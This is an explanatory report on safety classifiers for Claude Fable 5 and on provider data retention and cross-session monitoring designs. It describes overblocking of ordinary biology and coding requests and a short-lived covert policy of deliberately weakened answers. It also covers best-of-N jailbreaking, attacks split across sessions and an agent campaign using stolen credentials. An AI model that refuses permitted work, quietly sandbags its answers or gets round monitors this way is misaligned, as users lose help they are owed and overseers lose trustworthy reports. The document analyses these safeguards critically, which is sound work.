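The blocked questions were ordinary. One was about what happens to the energy that electrons give up in the electron transport chain, a step in how cells release energy. Another was about infrared spectroscopy, a routine way of identifying organic molecules. No computer security questions were blocked, which is surprising because Anthropic said that every cybersecurity topic would fall back. The tester suggests that the cyber classifier may detect code and practical operations rather than concepts, or may be better calibrated.

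Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample. The 73% rate for virology is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 45% and 92%, and the 0% rate for computer security is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. Fable blocked high school biology more often than virology, which the tester emphasizes, but a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in ten if the classifier treated the two subjects alike. The first 15 questions in a file also may not represent the subject, and researchers rarely work on isolated multiple-choice questions.

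The tester got hard errors, although Anthropic had promised a fallback to Opus. The test used Claude Code 2.1.161, while mcp.directory lists 2.1.170 as the earliest version that supports Fable 5. The old version may explain the missing fallback, but it wouldn't explain why the blocks correlated so closely with the subject.

### Weakened answers without a notice

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with one restriction that users weren't meant to see. It applied to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage describing it from the model's system card, a document about the model's safety and abilities. Fable would answer these requests itself instead of falling back to another model, but it would answer them less well than it could.

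The system card lists three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors shift the numbers inside the model in a chosen direction as it runs. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. With any of them, the user would see an ordinary reply under Fable's name.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the effect was concentrated. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. The share would have been lower if they were unusually heavy users.

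Criticism began within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported objections from open-source researchers and from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage".

Ready, whose small travel company trains its own ranking model, made the more practical complaint that he couldn't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake or a problem with no solution. This is a worse position than Famulare's, because a scientist who sees that Opus has taken over can check the answer, try again or complain, but may unknowingly build on a subtly bad answer from Fable. If a harmless training script in someone's project had set off the restriction by mistake, its owner would have had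 no reason to report an error.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Goldman. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's fuller explanation. Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must withstand attackers who probe it by watching when it triggers. The company had thought it could release an invisible one sooner, aim it more narrowly and cause very few false positives. It said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week.

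Anthropic warned that making the safeguards visible would make them easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. It published no measurements to support the claim that the hidden version made few mistakes, and outsiders could hardly have tested a safeguard that gave no sign when it triggered. Still, a somewhat higher error rate seems acceptable if users can see the mistakes and recover from them.

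### The return in July and the biology update in August

Anthropic had predicted that its new cybersecurity classifier would cause more false alarms in coding, and users noticed them soon after Fable 5 came back on 1 July, following the export controls. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, published by it-daily, described complaints on Reddit and elsewhere that the filters were blocking many software development tasks.

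Nobody published the rate of blocks before and after the change. The complaints match Anthropic's own warning, which makes them more believable than a few angry posts would be on their own. But a coding agent reads far more code than its user types, and neither Anthropic's announcement nor the complaints show whether the request or a file caused the blocks.

An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic expected the biggest improvement for people interpreting lab results, asking about symptoms or studying biology, and said clinicians would also get more help. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that some users' sessions had been stopping mid-task before the update, and that the overblocking had become a running joke.

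Dual-use requests still fell back to another model, by then the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A student with a question about natural selection had good reason to try Fable again, but there was much less reason for the historian, whose notes describe equipment and test results at a weapons plant.

### Why fewer fallbacks is not a false positive rate

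A fallback count mixes correct blocks with mistaken ones:

fallbacks = (harmless requests × false positive rate) + (harmful requests × detection rate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks, 950 on harmless requests and 50 on harmful ones, and the new classifier causes 150. If the new one still catches all 50 harmful requests, 100 harmless requests fall back. If it catches only 30, 120 harmless requests fall back. Total fallbacks drop by 85% in both cases, but in the second the new classifier misses 20 of the 50 harmful requests the old one caught.

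The number of harmless requests can also change. Biologists who stopped using Fable in June sent it no biology requests in July, so live traffic would produce fewer fallbacks even if the classifier stayed the same.

On average, probably fewer than 15% of biology requests still fall back. An 85% cut would leave roughly 15% if the original classifier had blocked nearly every biology request, but seven of the 15 college medicine questions in the June test got through even before the update. The share is much higher for a virologist, whose work consists largely of the subjects that Anthropic still blocks.

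In the August announcement, Anthropic describes false positives as cases where a classifier fires on "out-of-scope content". Dual-use research is in scope, so when an honest vaccine scientist's request falls back to a weaker model, that is a correct block by Anthropic's definition, even though the work is harmless. Anthropic could therefore publish a false positive rate close to zero while most of that scientist's requests still fell back.

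Anthropic's statements about billing have a similar gap. The help page where Anthropic justifies charging for biology blocks refers to false positive rates, but its developer guide refers to "low volumes of false positives", and neither gives a figure. If few people ask Fable about biology, a low volume of false positives can still mean that the classifier is wrong about a large share of them.

Less is public about harmful requests that get through. Anthropic said it had verified that the August classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but gave no number. There is more detailed evidence on cybersecurity. In more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch, outside testers found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour), although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.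 Another outside partner sent Fable harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them.

Those results, and the block rate of over 99% on the technique from Amazon's report, are encouraging for cybersecurity, but they don't show what share of harmful biology requests Fable's classifier missed before or after August. Retraining can make a classifier better at telling harmful text from harmless, more lenient, or both. Without a miss rate, nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the 85% came from each.

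### The rules for Fable 5.2

Anthropic now applies one set of rules to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. What happens after a block depends on the category.

| What the classifier flags | Which model answers instead | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Some frontier AI development | Opus 5 | Yes |
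| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | None | Yes |

The third category replaced the hidden restriction. It covers a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and low-level code for certain unusual chips. Anthropic says Fable can help with routine cybersecurity work but tells users to expect high fallback rates.

Opus 5, the replacement model, runs its own biology classifiers. In Claude Code, a biology flag on Opus 5 ends in a refusal because there is no further model to fall back to. A note about the production plant could therefore move the historian's request from Fable to Opus 5 and then stop it there. When both models flag a request in Claude Code, the user has to edit the prompt or start a new session.

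### What one flagged note costs

The Claude app switches models automatically unless the user turns this off. If one of the historian's 20 notes triggers the biology classifier, Opus 5 answers the request instead, and a label shows which model replied. The model picker then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation.

The historian can switch back to Fable by hand, but the same request may cause another fallback. Editing the request, as Anthropic suggests, helps only if the next search happens not to return the note that triggered the fallback.

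Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up fallback themselves. If they haven't, a block ends the request. The reply is marked as a successful response, with "refusal" as the reason it stopped, so software that checks only for errors won't detect the block. An agent without instructions for this case has no answer to continue from.

Once fallback is on, the system stores for about an hour which model served a conversation and sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model. This avoids paying for refusals that would probably be repeated, but the historian's follow-up about Thursday then goes to the weaker model without Fable's classifier checking it. These later replies aren't marked as new fallbacks, so the developer has to check the model name to identify them.

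Refusals cause more trouble in large unattended jobs. Suppose the historian submits all 3,000 notes as a batch to be summarized overnight. Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't work for batches, and each refused note comes back with the result "succeeded". Unless the software also checks the reason for stopping, the historian may think the job is complete. To finish it, someone has to collect the refused notes and resubmit them to another model.

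When an agent delegates work, the fallback settings on the developer's main request don't carry over to model calls made inside a tool, so each of those calls needs its own settings. In Claude Code, a subagent switches models automatically by default. If the user has chosen to be asked before each switch, the subagent fails instead, and the main agent receives an error and has to handle the unfinished task. This setting gives a historian more control while working at the desk, but it also ends a flagged turn when nobody is there to answer, so an overnight run is more likely to stop.

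The direct charges are usually modest. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens at launch, so a biology block on a request containing only the 20 notes, about 16,000 tokens, would cost 16 cents. A block late in a long task, with 200,000 tokens of context, could cost $2 before any discount for text already stored by the system. The historian would also pay for the Opus reply, but Anthropic credits the extra cost of loading the conversation into a second model.

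If the block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the input and for the words produced so far, whatever the category. Anthropic tells developers to treat that partial answer as incomplete and discard it unless a fallback model continues from it.

The loss of quality may matter more than the money spent on tokens. mcp.directory warns that someone who doesn't check which model is active can work for half a day with the wrong one. Opus might produce a good writing plan, but a historian who chose Fable for a difficult comparison of sources would want to know that Opus had done it instead before relying on the result.

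### Finding the passage responsible

Neither the notice in the app nor the response to developers identifies the passage that caused a block, so the user has to find it by elimination.

Starting Claude Code with `--safe-mode` can help a user find the cause of a block, because it turns off CLAUDE.md, connected tool servers, and added skills and scripts. If the block disappears, one of those was probably responsible, and the user can restore them one at a time to find which. If the block remains, possible causes include the request itself, the git status and the directory names, which Claude Code still sends in safe mode.

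For an archive, the historian would have to do the equivalent by hand, for example by starting a new conversation with ten of the 20 notes, checking whether the block recurs, and repeatedly halving whichever group triggers it. If a single note causes the block, about five tests will find it. But if two notes push the score over the threshold only when they appear together, separating them stops the block without showing which notes caused it.

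Each biology block during these tests may add a charge, because an attacker trying to map the classifier's limits would run much the same tests. Anthropic hid one safeguard in June because it feared probing. The same fear may explain why its notices are so vague, and honest users lose time as a result.

Users can report a mistaken block with the `/feedback` command in Claude Code or a thumbs-down on the fallback in the Claude app, and developers can use an appeal form. Security and life science professionals can also apply for Anthropic's verification programmes. Users who do not need Fable's extra ability can choose an Opus model from the start, which avoids the switch but not Opus's own checks.

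The historian's most reliable precaution is probably to keep outlines and deadlines in a separate folder and give the agent only that folder when asking for a timetable. This keeps the notes on the production plant out of the context, but the agent then can't take into account how much material the chapter has to cover, which a good timetable mainly depends on.

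## What is kept after a check, and who can see it

Moving the notes to a separate folder also helps because notes the agent never opens can't end up in the provider's logs. For the notes it does open, much of the privacy risk depends on whether the system keeps them after the classifier has scored them. If the system discards a note straight away, a mistake affects one request, but if it stores the note, a thief, a court or the historian's employer might get hold of it weeks later.

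### Five stages, from a score to a disclosure

The table shows what happens to one of the historian's notes on the production plant at five stages. Each stage generally reduces privacy more than the one above it.

| Stage | What happens to the note | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring only | The system scores the note, then discards the note and the score | A wrong verdict on one request |
| Keeping the verdict | A biology flag stays on the historian's account | The flag influences later decisions |
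| Keeping the text | The provider stores the note itself | Theft, a court order or a change of policy |
| Human reading | An employee opens the note | No deletion can undo the reading |
| Passing it on | The police, an employer or another company receives the note or the flag | The provider no longer controls its use |

A provider can skip stages. It might pass a flag to an employer, for example, without any of its own staff reading the note.

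A provider that stores a prompt also stores any retrieved notes the model received with the user's typed sentence. An agent sends its context again at each step, so if a historian's agent reads an interview with a retired official, a 90-step task could leave 90 copies of the interview in the logs. If the official later asked the historian to destroy the interview, deleting it from the archive wouldn't remove those copies.

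A classifier can score text without storing it. OpenAI keeps no abuse logs or other stored data for the moderation service that developers use to score text for their own products. The companies usually keep more data from the classifiers that guard their main models.

### Where consumers and businesses stand

Companies usually store consumers' text from the start. Anthropic retains what people on its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans send and receive, including in Claude Code, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It enforces its usage policy with both automated systems and human review, so an employee may read a flagged conversation. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists monitoring any content that people submit or exchange as one of the ways the company prevents misuse.

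Businesses can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement that the provider won't keep prompts or replies once it has processed a request. Under such agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* also makes an exception for flagged text, which lets the company keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged chat or session for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR. After a false positive, Anthropic could therefore keep a note for two years that it would otherwise have discarded within seconds. If one of the historian's 20 notes causes the flag, the stored input may include the other 19.

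ZDR does not cover several features that people would use to search an archive. OpenAI's vector stores keep the passages for its retrieval tool until the customer deletes them. Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, unless the customer has set an expiry date, and it keeps batch jobs for 29 days. The historian's overnight batch of 3,000 notes would leave copies with the provider even if the historian's institute had a ZDR agreement. To avoid this, the institute would have to search the archive on its own computers and send the model only the extracts needed.

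### Misuse that no single session reveals

Developers want to keep text because some attacks look harmless or unimportant when each request is viewed alone. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until one version gets through. Small chances of success add up over many attempts, as false alarms do across an archive. If each variation has an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 500 attempts will succeed about 92% of the time. A classifier that judges each request alone treats the five-hundredth attempt like the first, but anyone who saw the whole series would recognise the attack early on.

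Attackers can also divide a task into parts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes OpenAI's example of chats that each look like ordinary research but together reveal an attempted cyberattack. AI agents make this easier. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. One AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

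The provider doesn't need the same records to detect each of these threats. It could detect a run of near-identical blocked prompts from stored verdicts, because each prompt leaves a flag. The time, place and volume of requests might be enough to expose a stolen login. The provider needs the text, or something derived from it, mainly when each part of an attack gets a low score, because the scores alone don't show how the parts are connected. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time. How much it has to retain is still open to argument.

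Checking a month of the historian's work could be better or worse than checking one request. The month would include chapter drafts and letters from the publisher, which make the purpose clearer. But if the agent opened the same 20 notes on each of 20 working days, the record would contain 400 retrievals. A monitor that counted each retrieval as new evidence would report a month of sustained interest in weapons production, when the retrievals were evidence only that the historian owned 20 notes.

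OpenAI expects broader context to help separate legitimate activity from misuse. That seems likely in some cases, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave an error rate when announcing its system for checking across sessions.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic acted on the argument for storage when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It made them its first "Covered Models", meaning models powerful enough to need extra safeguards, and required all prompts and replies to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* described the 30 days as a minimum. The rule now also covers versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models.

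The change mainly affected organisations with ZDR. They could keep ZDR for older models, but had to switch on retention in any workspace where they wanted to use Fable. Otherwise, Anthropic's system returned an error for requests to Fable.

Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic's staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Eligible organisations can also add their own encryption keys and audit logs. These measures are serious protections against casual snooping, but they do less for someone whose archive contains alarming material, because a flag can both give reviewers access and extend storage beyond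 30 days.

Some customers objected to where the data would go. Amazon Web Services (AWS) warned users of Bedrock, its service for running AI models, that once they opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". TomAnthony quoted the warning in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, a post that got 413 points on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. According to Anthropic's current help page, data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS, so Anthropic or Amazon seems to have changed the arrangement.

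Data retention was a larger problem for regulated businesses. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because of privacy rules, including the GDPR. The GDPR doesn't forbid 30 days' storage outright, but storage creates duties. Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that a business which adds another holder of sensitive data has to notify its own customers and update contracts.

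### OpenAI's rules for businesses

OpenAI also keeps text for up to 30 days by default when businesses use its models through its API, the interface for other companies' software. It can keep the text longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to prevent harm. OpenAI offers several alternatives to this default and can impose some of them.

| Arrangement | What OpenAI keeps for abuse monitoring | Can its staff read the text? |
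|---|---|---|
| Default | Logs that may include prompts, replies and classifier results | Not ruled out |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Logs without prompts or replies | No |
| ZDR | Logs without prompts or replies | No |
| Private Retention | Encrypted logs that include customers' text | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Text that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Yes |

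Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR treat abuse logs the same way, but ZDR also stops customers from using a setting that stores replies for later use. Customers need OpenAI's approval for either arrangement and are responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

OpenAI can withdraw its approval of either arrangement for a particular customer and model, with written notice, and apply Private Retention or Safety Retention instead. It reserves Safety Retention for when it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under Safety Retention, the classifier's output determines which private text people may read, so a false positive on the historian's notes could let an OpenAI employee read them.

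Suspected images of child sexual abuse are an exception to nearly everything in the table. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them. If the classifier detects a possible abuse image, OpenAI keeps it for manual review even if the customer has ZDR, and US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material. If a telehealth company with a ZDR agreement submitted a parent's photograph of a child's infection, like the ones Google flagged in 2021, and the classifier flagged it, the agreement wouldn't prevent a reviewer from seeing it.

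### Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across sessions without letting its staff read the text (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI wanted the context that reveals risks over time without needing access to customers' sensitive data.

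The customer first sets up storage on infrastructure it controls. When its software sends a request, the model answers and OpenAI's existing checks score that exchange in isolation. The text of the exchange stays in the customer's storage, where OpenAI's automated systems analyse it together with related exchanges. If the systems find a risk, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI's staff get only the risk's category and severity.

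OpenAI can use that short signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can look up the conversation in its own records and investigate. If the customer wants to appeal or explain what its employee was doing, it can send OpenAI the relevant text.

OpenAI planned a second version for text stored on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Its current documentation describes a similar arrangement, Private Retention, in which OpenAI instead promises that staff won't review the text "unless required by applicable law". Customer-held keys protect the text better than that promise, because staff without the keys can't read it whatever the company's policy is.

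The rollout was due to start in September. OpenAI's documentation now lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who meet its technical requirements, and refers them to a setup guide and a technical white paper.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September 2026. It designed the system with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest American banks. Customers can choose independently whether to store the data themselves, whether to hold the encryption keys, and whether to have only automated systems review the data.

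With all three options on, the prompt and reply go to the customer's cloud storage after the model answers. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. Automated systems then examine a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen logins. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the length of the window.

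If the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor replies. The customer's security team can collect the case from its storage or have it sent to the software it uses to track other security alerts. Anthropic's staff don't review it.

EFS took almost three months to reach a wider group of customers. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported its release on 23 November, and Pogorelec describes it as a public beta. It is available through Anthropic's own developer platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. In the meantime, Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1, so it was willing to run these models without storing those customers' text. It may have judged large, well-known businesses to be a low risk, but the decision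 weakens the claim that safety requires storage for every customer.

The table compares the two designs.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer, or OpenAI in a second version | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses to |
| What runs the check | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud provider's on Bedrock and Google-managed services |
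| What signal leaves | A category and severity go to OpenAI, and a full alert goes to the customer | A Safety Case without prompts or replies goes to the customer |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer, though OpenAI may act on the signal | The customer |
| Who is eligible | Approved business and API customers | Organisations that apply and that Anthropic accepts |

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage. Under EFS, Anthropic won't run its hosted agents or accept new batch jobs, so the historian's institute would have to process the 3,000 notes one request at a time.

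### Machines still read the text

Both designs keep stored text away from the developer's staff but not from its classifier, which can't judge text that is still encrypted. As The Stack noted when Anthropic announced EFS, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Someone who objects to an AI company's software inspecting a diary gets only a better guarantee from either product about what happens after the inspection.

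The customer also has to trust that guarantee. Gogia considers the design entirely workable, since security companies have long relied on signals derived from data they don't keep. Gogia thinks the hard part is verifying that the system does what the provider claims.

Hardware could help customers verify which program reads their text. In confidential computing, a program runs in a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read. Remote attestation lets the processor send a signed statement identifying the program that is running. A customer could then release its decryption key only to a classifier that an outside expert had examined, and withhold it from a program that copied the text elsewhere.

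Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these techniques offer stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems and acknowledges difficulties with software updates, incidents and appeals. Updates are difficult because each retrained classifier is a different program. Anthropic changed its biology classifier substantially within three months of launching Fable 5. At that pace, a customer would have to keep deciding whether to trust a program that nobody outside the company had examined. OpenAI didn't mention either technique in its August preview.

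### What a flag gives away

A category and a severity may look like almost nothing compared with the text of an interview, but they can still be revealing. The rarer a flag is, the more it tells its recipient. Information theory measures this in bits:

information in a flag = log₂(1 / share of customers who get one)

If one customer in 1,000 gets a biology flag in a given month, a flag reveals about ten bits of information about that customer, as much as the answers to ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The absence of a flag reveals almost nothing. A run of high-severity biology flags in April could show that a small drug company had started a confidential project, and roughly what it was about.

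Flags may also last longer than the text that triggered them. OpenAI set no time limit on its signals in the August preview. Anthropic keeps classifier results under ordinary ZDR, and when it announced EFS, it didn't say whether it would also keep a record of the flags it sends to customers. A label such as "biology, high severity" is harder to challenge once the text is gone, because the person it describes can no longer point to the harmless passage that caused it.

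### Flags on an employee's notes

Anthropic presents customer review as an advantage of EFS. Some businesses have strict rules about who may see legal advice or drug-safety reports, and their own staff are already cleared to see them. Review by those staff makes sense for a client's file, but it is less reassuring for an employee whose assistant has opened personal notes.

Suppose the historian works at a university that uses EFS, and the archive contains a draft complaint about the head of department. The agent retrieves the complaint along with the notes on the production plant, and the notes trigger a flag. Under the 30-day rule, the only people likely to open the session would have been a few approved Anthropic staff who didn't know the historian, and a log they couldn't change would have recorded each access. Under EFS, the university decides who can open its storage and keeps the access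 log itself. Its staff know the head of department and can affect the historian's career.

Employers that don't use EFS may also have long records. Anthropic lets organisations retrieve data about their members' use of Claude through its Compliance API. It stores transcripts of sessions that run on employees' own machines, such as those in Claude Code, for six years unless the organisation sets a different period. It doesn't capture local sessions covered by ZDR. The six-year period matters more than Anthropic's 30 days to someone worried mainly about their employer.

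A university could reduce the risk with ordinary rules, such as telling employees when a flag concerns them, requiring two people to approve access to a session, and keeping line managers out of the process. Neither developer required such rules when it announced its product. In terms of contextual integrity, the recipient of the information has changed from a distant company to an employer, which can be more serious for the person concerned.

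### Who can't use these designs

Consumers get neither product. OpenAI's covers business and API customers, and The Next Web notes that ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Anthropic offers EFS only to organisations, and completing the form in its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* doesn't guarantee access.

One practical reason is that storing the text yourself requires a cloud account, encryption keys and somebody to read the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that regulated companies now have to supply those reviewers themselves. A historian working alone also couldn't sensibly review alerts about their own work, since a dishonest user would clear every one.

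But part of the protection doesn't depend on who owns the storage. A developer could keep consumers' text encrypted on its own servers, let only automated systems examine it, and delete it after a fixed period, as OpenAI already does for some businesses under Private Retention. Staff would then see only a category and a severity unless the user appealed. The developer would lose the help of human reviewers, who now catch some mistakes before they affect users. People whose archives hold medical letters and other people's secrets might still be better off with this arrangement, and a developer could let them choose.

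### Correcting mistakes without seeing the text

Someone has to compare a flag with the text to find out whether the flag was right. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers are still useful for confirming misuse and clearing false positives. Human review therefore can correct errors even though it reduces privacy, but Google's reviewers also misjudged the father's medical photographs.

When only the customer can read the text, the developer has to learn about errors from the customer. It could learn a good deal from one word per flag. Suppose a customer runs a million sessions in a month, the monitor flags 200 of them, and the customer's reviewers confirm misuse in ten. The other 190 flags were false positives, and since almost all the sessions were harmless,

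false positive rate ≈ 190 / 1,000,000 = 0.019%

An estimated 5% of flags were correct, and the true figure is probably between 2% and 9%. The developer can calculate both the estimate and the range without any text. It could also publish them, and specialists would learn far more from them than from the fallback counts Anthropic has released so far.

This works only if customers report honestly and carefully. A company that wants to keep its access has a reason to call every flag a false alarm, and a busy reviewer may close cases without opening them. The counts also don't show what caused the errors. A developer needs examples to retrain the classifier, and Shire and Kim's experiments with injection detectors suggest that invented examples aren't an adequate substitute for real ones.

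A better method would be for the developer to run a new version of the classifier inside the customer's storage, on flagged text that the customer's reviewers had already judged, and take away only the totals. If the old version raised 190 false alarms and the new one raised 60 while still catching all ten real cases, the update would be a clear improvement for that customer. Neither company promised such tests in its announcement, and the customer would have to keep the text long enough to run them.

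Missed attacks are harder to count. Reviewers open only the sessions that the monitor flags, so they learn of an attack it missed only if a victim, the police or another company reports it. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic could then go back through a month of text. If the customer stored the text instead, Anthropic would need the customer's help, and a customer whose own employee was responsible might be slow to give it.

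OpenAI's appeals have a different weakness. If a mistaken signal leads OpenAI to restrict an account, the customer can contest the decision by sharing the text, but that means giving up the privacy it chose the product for. For the historian's institute, that text might be an interview with a retired official who spoke in confidence. The institute could black out the name and personal details, but each removal would leave OpenAI's reviewer with less to judge by.
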